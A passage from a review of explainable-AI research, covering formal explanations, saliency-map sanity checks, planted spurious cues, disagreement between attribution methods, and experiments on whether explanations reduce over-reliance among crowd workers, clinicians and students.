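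Work on reducing the computation these explanations require has continued through 2026. *Slice and Explain* (2026) divides the input domain into slices, and *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a technique that avoids repeated calls to the solver. *FAME* (2026) reports the first abstract explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 dataset, where exact methods are intractable. It also measures how far its explanations might be from minimal ones. This is progress, but CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than the frames from a car's camera.

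A proof guarantees that an abductive explanation is faithful to the model, which SHAP and LIME cannot do, but the explanation can still include irrelevant features. In the suppressor example, the model predicts z = 1 only when x₁ is greater than x₂, so if either reading can vary widely, the explanation must again include the irrelevant x₂ along with x₁. The proof also guarantees only that the prediction would stay the same, not that it is correct, so a set of pixels that provably makes a network miss a pedestrian is a valid abductive explanation. For safety, it seems more useful to give the solver a safety requirement directly, as engineers do when they verify a network's behaviour.

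### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

For large image networks, researchers have had to rely on experiments instead of proofs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two experiments that require little computation. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that describes what a network has learned should change substantially in both experiments.

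Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which maps the regions that matter to a network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, a popular method, failed. It works like the plain gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the maps look much cleaner. Its maps did not change however much of the network was random, and neither did those of Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Both methods' maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning, so an engineer who used such a map to debug a network would mostly be looking at the outlines in the photograph.

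Integrated gradients gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone who looked only at the picture would have missed this, so the experiment's most solid lesson is that a plausible appearance is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

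The verdicts on particular methods are less certain. A photograph of a single object may give similar maps for a trained and a random network because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. Guided BackProp then passed, as did plain gradients, so the checks gave no reason to prefer either. The paper keeps the requirement that a map must depend on the model it explains.

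The sanity checks are also easy to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that a modest change to an existing method can be enough. Developers still run the check that randomizes a model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image model designed to be readable patch by patch, and finds that the model's maps change a lot when its weights are random. This result rules out one serious defect but doesn't show that the maps highlight the right things.

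### Planted cues

To test whether a map highlights the right things, researchers need to know already what the network relies on. One way is to plant a spurious cue in the training data, a detail that predicts the label there but has no real connection with it, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of sick patients. Finding such cues is among the most valuable things an explanation could do for safety, because a network that relies on one may score well in testing and then fail in another hospital.

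A benchmark's ground truth is easy to get wrong. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced a dataset in which some features should matter more than others, and found that certain methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) objected that networks in such benchmarks can often use different features to predict the same label. If the background and the object both predict the label, a network may use either, and nobody can say which one the attribution map should show.

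Zhou and colleagues tested explanation methods on networks whose deciding feature was known. They took photographs of pairs of similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colour. Only the alteration could predict the label, so a network with high accuracy had to be using it. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy. A good attribution map for these networks should put nearly all of its score inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods, with an average of 69%, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have put about 40% of its score there. Watermarks were easier to find when they were present than when their absence was the reason for a prediction.

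The same team ran a similar test on beer reviews, changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Nothing else distinguished the two classes, so the network, which was over 97% accurate, must have relied on the articles. Many people had read attention weights as a measure of each word's importance, but the articles made up 7.9% of the words and got only 8.6% of the attention.

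In practice, developers don't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. To confirm which networks relied on a cue, they added it to ordinary images. This switched the prediction to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time in the defective networks and less than 10% of the time in the normal ones. For images containing the tag, they then compared saliency maps from four methods with an ideal map that showed only the tag, using a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

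| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Network ignores the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The bottom row shows that the maps highlighted the tag fairly strongly even when the network ignored it, which makes the top row less encouraging. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the defective one (0.71). The maps probably highlighted the tag because it has sharp edges, which many saliency methods pick out anyway. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no such edges.

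Adebayo and colleagues also compared the defective and normal networks on images without any cue, the only images that an unsuspecting developer would have. They concluded that the maps gave no clear warning. In the hand X-rays, though, three of the four methods had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 between defective and normal networks, which is weak by the team's own standard, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on such comparisons and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. However, a developer usually has just one network and no normal one to compare it with.

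### Disagreement between methods

Haufe and colleagues report that different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, though they give no rate, and that the metrics for judging faithfulness also rank the methods inconsistently. A developer can therefore choose the metric that makes a preferred method look best. A developer who wants to deceive people can also make a model's explanations look harmless.

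Two versions of SHAP can give the same feature scores with opposite signs. This happens in the suppressor example when the disturbance d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The common version, which assumes independent features, gives x₁ = 4 a score of 4 and x₂ = 3 a score of −3. Lundberg and Lee's original definition accounts for the dependence between the features. Under that definition, if x₂ is revealed first, it gives no information about z, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 1. If x₁ is revealed first, z = 1 becomes about 88% likely, which raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.76, and x₂ adds the remaining 0.24. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.88 for x₁ and 0.12 for x₂. The scores add up to 1 in both versions, but x₂ counts heavily against the prediction in the first and slightly in favour of it in the second.

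Both versions are correct, but they measure different things. The common version measures how the formula's output changes when someone changes one input at a time, while the original measures how informative each reading is about the output. A user can't tell from a bar chart labelled "SHAP" which version it shows.

Retraining can also change an explanation. In another of their tests with beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of network eleven times, and its accuracy was above 97% each time. The share of attention on the words that determined the label averaged 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one run nearly all the attention was on those words, and in others hardly any. A developer's review of one version's explanations might therefore not apply to the next version, which is the one shipped.

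### Readable models and the case for debugging

Rudin recommends avoiding such problems by using readable models instead, at least for high-stakes decisions. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues gives this some support, since the problem it identifies does not arise for linear models.

Haufe and colleagues reply that readable models can mislead in the same way as attributions. Even the simple formula x₁ − x₂ puts a weight on an irrelevant feature. Nobody can tell from the weights alone whether x₂ is a cause, a symptom or a correction for noise, because that depends on how the data arose. They concede that a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate. Their objection is correct, but readable models still have an advantage over attributions, because someone who reads x₁ − x₂ can see the subtraction and ask what it is for, which they couldn't do from the scores 4 and −3.

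Readable text models can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues tested models that select a few words from a review and classify it using only those words. The selection is therefore faithful in the sense that the classifier sees nothing else. When only articles (words such as "the" and "a") determined the label, these models selected them almost perfectly, far better than attention did. When some articles determined the label and others were decoys, the models often selected decoys as well, which misled anyone trying to work out which words mattered.

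Attributions have helped to debug some classifiers. LIME showed that one image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them, and Haufe and colleagues cite a case in which explanation methods helped to uncover a classifier's reliance on a watermark. The planted-cue experiments are consistent with these successes. They suggest that attributions can confirm that a classifier relies on a visible cue the developer already suspects, if the developer computes them for images that contain the cue and for the class associated with it.

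A developer who already suspects a cue can test for it directly by adding it to some images, removing it from others, and counting how often the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which of their networks were defective. Attributions are therefore most useful for suggesting which cues to test. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary experiment, which is usually acceptable, and even a method that finds only some of the cues is worth running. Experiments with people are needed to determine whether developers actually find faulty models this way.

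Safety assurance is harder because it requires grounds for believing that no dangerous cue remains. Maps with nothing suspicious in them provide little evidence of this, because the methods miss cues like the blurred background. As a partial remedy, Zhou and colleagues suggest testing the explanation method on networks with planted cues before using it on the real one. This would measure the method's rates of misses and false alarms, which a safety case could cite, though only for the kinds of cue that someone had thought to plant.

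## Experiments with lay users

An explanation can pass every computational test and still not help the person who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers ask people to make a series of decisions, such as whether a review is positive or whether a defendant will reoffend. They randomly assign each person to one of three groups. The first gets no AI, the second gets the model's prediction without an explanation (AI-only support), and the third gets the prediction with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often each group is right and how often the two groups with AI accept a wrong prediction.

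Without an AI-only group, which receives the AI's advice but no explanation, researchers cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

### Why the AI should be about as accurate as the people

Suppose people make 100 two-choice decisions with an AI that is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. They get 64 answers right by accepting right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice, which leaves only the right answer, so they score 74. With explanations, they accept 92% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, and score 73.6 + 6 = 79.6.

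Accuracy has improved, but over-reliance has risen from 50% to 70%, which someone looking only at accuracy would miss. A person who accepted all the advice without reading it would have scored 80. If the AI had been right on only 60 cases, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the score from 68 to 67.2.

If the AI is about as accurate as the people using it, they gain nothing by accepting its advice blindly and can improve only by telling good advice from bad. Similar accuracy also leaves more room for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

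In many early experiments, people and the AI were not similarly accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight studies in which explanations had seemed to help, and concludes that in all of them the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%.

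### Three sets of experiments without a benefit

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) used all three conditions. The researchers recruited 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into six groups of 50. Each participant predicted either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They made 50 decisions each and learned after every one whether they had been right. The explanations were short if-then rules, each meant to be sufficient for the model's prediction regardless of the other features of the person being judged.

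On the income task, people with AI support did significantly better than people without it, whether or not they also saw explanations, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly. On the reoffending task, neither the advice nor the explanations made a significant difference. People followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, and explanations did not significantly change this. Of the 200 people who saw advice, 14 were more accurate than the AI, and only four of those had explanations.

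The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small benefit. The reoffending task is the fairer test of reliance, because people scored 63.7% without help and the AI scored about 69%. On the income task, the AI scored about 84%, so people could do well by agreeing with it.

Bansal and colleagues matched the accuracy of people and AI more closely. Their participants judged beer reviews or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87%, 85% and 67% on these tasks. The team then chose examples on which the AI scored 84% for both kinds of review and 65% for the logic questions. The study had 1,626 participants, with around 100 in each condition. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying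 the AI.

The comparison group saw the AI's prediction and its percentage confidence. This is a tougher comparison than AI-only support, because the explanations had to add something to the confidence figure. For reviews, the explanations highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. For logic questions, they were arguments of at most two sentences, adapted from a test-preparation book. Some versions also argued for the second most likely answer, either always or only when the AI's confidence was low.

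On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's prediction and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy beyond showing the AI's confidence. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers did no better than LIME's, so the quality of LIME's highlights was probably not the main problem.

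Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explanations improved participants' accuracy by 5% over showing the AI's confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed the mistakes and become wary. One participant wrote that they had stopped taking the AI's advice after two incorrect answers.

These results could be specific to post-hoc explanations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula had either two features or eight, and the simpler one added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Everyone saw the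 same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation could account for differences between the groups.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model more closely than other participants did, although they would have done better if they had. When the model badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth.

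These participants had a perfectly faithful explanation, and the simple formula demonstrably helped them understand the model, but they became worse at catching its error. An explanation can therefore pass the first two steps of the chain from explanation to safety and fail the third.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out why seeing the formula had put people at a disadvantage. In one, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the other, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to people who saw the warning, but it was again a disadvantage for those who didn't. The researchers think the coefficients distracted people from the odd apartment.

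The evidence on errors comes from only a few apartments, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. The researchers also point out that they designed the trap by reading the formula and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms. Seeing the model helped people who were looking for a defect in advance, but not those using it to estimate a price.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

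Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they would gain from a right answer. In a simple version of this account, checking is worthwhile when

(chance that the AI is wrong) × (value of a right answer) > effort of checking.

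If the AI errs in 20% of cases and a right answer earns 50 cents, a check that always finds and fixes the error adds 10 cents per case on average, so it is worth no more than that in effort. An explanation helps by making the check easier. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no reason to read it, and Vasconcelos and colleagues think this was true of many earlier experiments.

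The study tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. The explanation showed the AI's route, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

| Study | New participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the route | Highlighted routes reduced over-reliance in 50×50 mazes, but not in 10×10 or 25×25 mazes |
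| 2 | 170 | Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right…") | More over-reliance with written directions |
| 3 | 31 | How clearly the route showed its errors | No over-reliance when the route changed colour after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | One cent or 50 cents per right answer | Less over-reliance for 50 cents |
| 5 | 76 | How much people valued the explanations | They valued them more in harder mazes and when they were easier to understand |

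The written directions gave the same route as the highlights but worked no better than no explanation, which supports the claim that effort matters. But the theory also predicted a benefit in medium mazes, which did not appear. The 0% in the third study comes from only 15 people.

Mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations. The researchers made every explanation accurate, and an AI error always appeared as a line through a wall. A saliency map gives no equally obvious sign of a wrong prediction.

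### Making people think first

Designers can also get people to put in more effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with designs that slowed people down, for instance by making them wait for the advice or decide before seeing it. As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise the results, people accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted correct advice less often. They did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

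The third apartment experiment supports the same conclusion, because the visible formula did not mislead people who had first made their own estimates. The warning in the fourth experiment was even simpler, and it helped whether or not people saw the formula.

### Whether people can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Weld, who also worked on the Bansal experiments, argues that an explanation produces complementary performance only to the extent that it lets someone check the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its prediction. A user may then accept a wrong prediction because its explanation is plausible. If a correct prediction has a poor explanation, the user may reject it or have to solve the problem from scratch.

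Highlighted text makes some AI answers easier to verify than others. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia saying that it was Ulm, that sentence confirms the answer. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check whether the critic was disappointed overall. Mazes are like the Einstein example, because finding a route is slow but following one is quick. A valid route confirms the exit the AI chose, but a route that goes through a wall doesn't rule that exit out, because another route might lead to it.

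On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, because a valid route is valid however the AI found it. This relaxes the first requirement in the chain from explanation to safety, at least when users can check answers directly. It also means that explanations can help less in tasks such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, where no information available at the time can confirm the answer.

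Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that explanations let people check the AI's recommendation in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 showed it, and in those three people did as well with the AI's recommendation and confidence alone, so the explanations were not clearly the cause.

The split is suspiciously clean, since Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking when the outcomes were already published. One of their five successes is a trivia experiment that Bansal and colleagues had listed among the studies without complementary performance. Fok and Weld's argument still explains the maze results well, but it should be tested in experiments where someone classifies the explanations before seeing the outcomes.

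Explanations may also add less to safety when an answer is easy to check, because a program might be able to check it too. A few lines of code can check whether a route crosses a wall, without the lapses that fatigue causes in people. Explanations would add most where people can check an answer but a program can't, as may be the case with a passage from a document.

### Trusting too much or trusting the wrong answers

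Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the AI gives the same advice about both, but only one repays. Under this definition, a bank clerk should have accepted the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, with no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever is more likely to be right, the AI or the human.

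Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned a similar idea into a measurement. They look at cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's and separate two ways of losing points. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In their notation,

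reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀), and discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

R is the score of an ideal chooser who picks the better of the AI's and the person's answers in each case. R₀ is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following the person. Rᵐ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the real user does, and B is the real user's score.

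For example, suppose a user and an AI disagree on ten two-choice questions, and the AI is right on six. A user who could always tell which of them was right would score 10, and one who always followed the AI would score 6. The actual user follows the AI seven times, which allows at most nine right answers. But two of those seven answers are wrong, and the user rejects one right answer from the AI, so the score is 7. The reliance loss is (10 − 9)/4, or 25%, and the discrimination loss is (9 − 7)/4, or 50%.

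Guo and colleagues applied this to Bansal's logic questions. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, and no type of explanation significantly reduced either loss. The main calculation assumes an ideal chooser who could learn from the data exactly where the AI fails. That is a demanding standard, but a more cautious version of the calculation supported the same conclusions.

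This is consistent with the finding that people accepted wrong advice, but it changes the remedy. Telling them to trust the AI less in general would have achieved little, because they needed help to recognise which answers were wrong. Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton on predicting re-arrest. Making people decide before they saw the advice brought their overall reliance closer to the ideal, but their discrimination loss was slightly higher.

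The framework also implies that an explanation would not help an ideal chooser, because it adds no information to the case and the advice. This assumes the chooser already knows how the AI behaves. Real people don't know this and have limited time, so explanations could still help them.

### Recent experiments and language models

An explanation can't help people decide if they don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants chose first, then saw the AI's advice, in most conditions with an explanation, and chose again. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, as a test of attention. Of those tested, 87% missed it, though they had passed an ordinary attention check. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less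 than five seconds on the explanation.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and people had little reason to read on. Advice still raised accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3% among the 283 people analysed, close to the AI's 73%. People who took longer over their final choice were no more accurate. People spent roughly half as long on advice that agreed with their first choice as on advice that didn't, so they may not read an explanation when they and the AI make the same mistake.

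Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested such explanations on two kinds of problem. For visual puzzles, they divided 100 students into five groups. Students without AI scored 24.6%, and the four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who saw explanations written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did not score significantly higher than those who saw only the AI's prediction.

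The result was very different with LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and one set of explanations, and the researchers chose questions that it answered correctly 60% of the time. Each group had 20 students.

| What students saw | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
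| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is the best result for explanations among these experiments. Students who saw the language model's explanations accepted more right advice and corrected more wrong advice, and they beat the AI by 12.5 percentage points. If they had simply deferred to the AI more often, they would have corrected less of its wrong advice. But the groups were small, and because no group worked without AI, the experiment can't show whether students did better than they would have alone. Even with these explanations, they left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

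The result fits poorly with Fok and Weld's view that the short arguments in Bansal's logic task do not let people check the answer. The expert explanations in the new experiment came from Bansal's study and did much worse than the language model's. Perhaps the language model's explanations included more of the reasoning, so readers could find the faulty step. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one, but they changed the task, the AI model and the explanations together, so their experiments cannot identify the cause. There is another reason not to generalise from 20 students: in the earlier 2026 experiment, people rejected wrong advice about as often with natural-language explanations as without them.

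### Do explanations help more when the AI is wrong?

DARPA's programme reported that explanations help users recognise when an AI is wrong. An experiment with book reviews supports this, and one with hard mazes supports it to some extent, because explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice. Experiments with beer reviews, Bansal's logic questions and an oddly shaped apartment provide evidence against it. When users saw a language model's explanations of LSAT answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but by nearly 27 when it was right.

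Cohen and colleagues also tested the claim directly, with 27 students who solved visual puzzles in stages. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of the students' answers were right after they saw its prediction, and the same share were right after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The difference between these changes was not significant, but with so few students the study could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. The students' confidence rose significantly after the explanation. DARPA's finding may hold for explanations that expose an error, but it does not reliably hold for explanations in general.

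### What crowd-worker tasks leave open

Most of the participants were online workers who earned a few dollars for a short session. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts in high-stakes work, such as medical diagnosis. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people checked more carefully for 50 cents than for one cent, which suggests that someone responsible for a patient would check more carefully than these participants did. But a professional who is tired, short of time, or has used the same system for years may check less carefully.

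The errors in these experiments were also far too common. In the tasks with a definite right answer, the AI was wrong between 16% and 40% of the time, because researchers need plenty of errors to study. If a system errs once in a thousand cases, someone who makes 50 decisions has about a 5% chance of meeting an error, and an experiment would need 20 such people to observe one error on average. Users who have seen hundreds of right answers in a row may well check less than people who meet a mistake every few minutes. Many participants also learned immediately whether each decision was right, which users of real systems often don't. The share of errors that crowd workers catch therefore can't simply go into a safety case as the share that a system's operators will catch.

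## Experiments with clinicians and developers

Professionals ought to get more out of explanations than crowd workers do. A psychiatrist who reads that a model chose a drug because of the patient's insomnia can say whether that is a good reason, and a data scientist can go back to the training data to look into anything odd. The psychiatrist has to accept or reject one recommendation, while the data scientist may have to decide whether anyone should use the model.

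### Choosing an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose drugs for depressed patients described in writing. Five senior specialists had rated each drug for each patient as the best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0). Each clinician judged five cases without AI and 12 with recommendations from a simulated AI. The AI recommended a best choice in eight of the 12 and a poor one in four, so a clinician who always followed it would have averaged 0.667 on those 12 cases.

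Clinicians' scores averaged 0.357 without the AI and 0.356 with it. Correct recommendations did not significantly improve their scores, but wrong ones significantly lowered them. The explanations varied from case to case.

| Explanation | Score after correct advice | Score after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo (a remark that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
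| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Relevant prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The list of features is the closest of these to a feature attribution. It was the only explanation that, combined with wrong advice, left clinicians significantly below their unaided score. Clinicians given wrong advice scored 0.262 with the feature list and 0.298 with no explanation, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the data don't show that feature lists make wrong advice more harmful. None of the explanations measurably protected clinicians from wrong advice. The prescribing rules came closest, which would make sense if explanations help mainly by letting people check an answer, though that difference could also be due to chance.

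The clinicians lost the most by ignoring good advice. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it. The low scores may also partly reflect how the answers were scored. If practising psychiatrists agree so little with a panel of five specialists, the "right" drug is probably less certain than the scoring implies.

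### Diagnosis with a biased model

A diagnosis of pneumonia or heart failure is easier to confirm than the choice of the best antidepressant. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. These clinicians reviewed descriptions, chest X-rays and test results of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each clinician was due to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the regions of the X-ray that the model had used.

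Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| AI support | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, or about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps could have slightly increased the harm or removed more than half of it. They are very unlikely to have removed all of it.

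This was a favourable test for explanations because the maps revealed the bias. One model rated pneumonia likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that its maps highlighted signs such as low bone density, which reveals a patient's age but not what is wrong with the lungs. Michigan Engineering describes a patient without pneumonia whose map highlighted areas outside the lungs, and some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. The maps showed what the model relied on, but this did not prevent those clinicians' errors. The published results don't show whether the clinicians missed what the highlighted areas implied or understood it and still followed the prediction.

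The experiment bears directly on policy because the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so that clinicians could review it. A bias of this kind also affects the same group of patients every time. A hospital could adopt such a model, see its average diagnostic accuracy rise, and still give worse diagnoses to patients over 80.

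Written cases leave out much of what protects real patients. Participants in these two experiments could not examine the patient again, order another scan or ask a colleague, any of which might have exposed a wrong diagnosis. But they were also spared the workload of looking after a dozen other patients at the same time, which might have led to more mistakes.

Better-controlled evidence is scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map, one more correct reading in 125, was not statistically significant. Some of the more encouraging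 results come from experiments that could not have revealed over-reliance. For instance, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

### Text and saliency maps on chest X-rays

Readers of a saliency (heat) map have to work out what a bright patch means, but a written explanation can state the meaning directly. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of explanation on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays. The study was aimed at people who were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, each with a finding suggested by an AI, such as "pneumonia", and judged whether the finding was present. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 images, with a saliency map for 20, with a short text in the style of a radiology report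 for 20, and with both for 20. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who had only the text were right less often than those who had both text and map (by 7.3 percentage points) or only the map (by 6.2 points). The text made them more inclined to agree with the AI.

Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. A medically correct explanation can still be unfaithful, since it may accurately describe a shadow on the lung that played no part in the model's prediction. Such an explanation can do harm. When the AI was wrong, participants agreed with it 10.1 points more often with a relatively accurate explanation than with none.

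Text and map together improved accuracy when a right suggestion came with a sound explanation or a wrong suggestion came with a poor one. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without an explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with the map alone. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the advice, the map alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, which was just short of statistical significance.

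A hospital cannot show only the explanations that match, because it would need to know which suggestions were wrong. It could look for a model whose explanations tend to get visibly worse when its predictions do. Kayser's model had this tendency, but the combination still brought no significant benefit overall.

Clinicians' stated preferences would have misled a hospital choosing which type of explanation to use. Participants ranked text explanations first and saliency maps last. They thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same network made all the predictions.

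### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

Text that makes people more likely to agree with an AI harms those who already trust it too much, but it might help those who trust it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) built a system based on this idea in *Adjust for Trust*. After each of 30 decisions, users learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was 4 or lower, the next recommendation came with an argument for it. If the rating was above 8, the next recommendation came with one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Otherwise, users saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

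Doctors' trust in the AI was correlated with their mistakes. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

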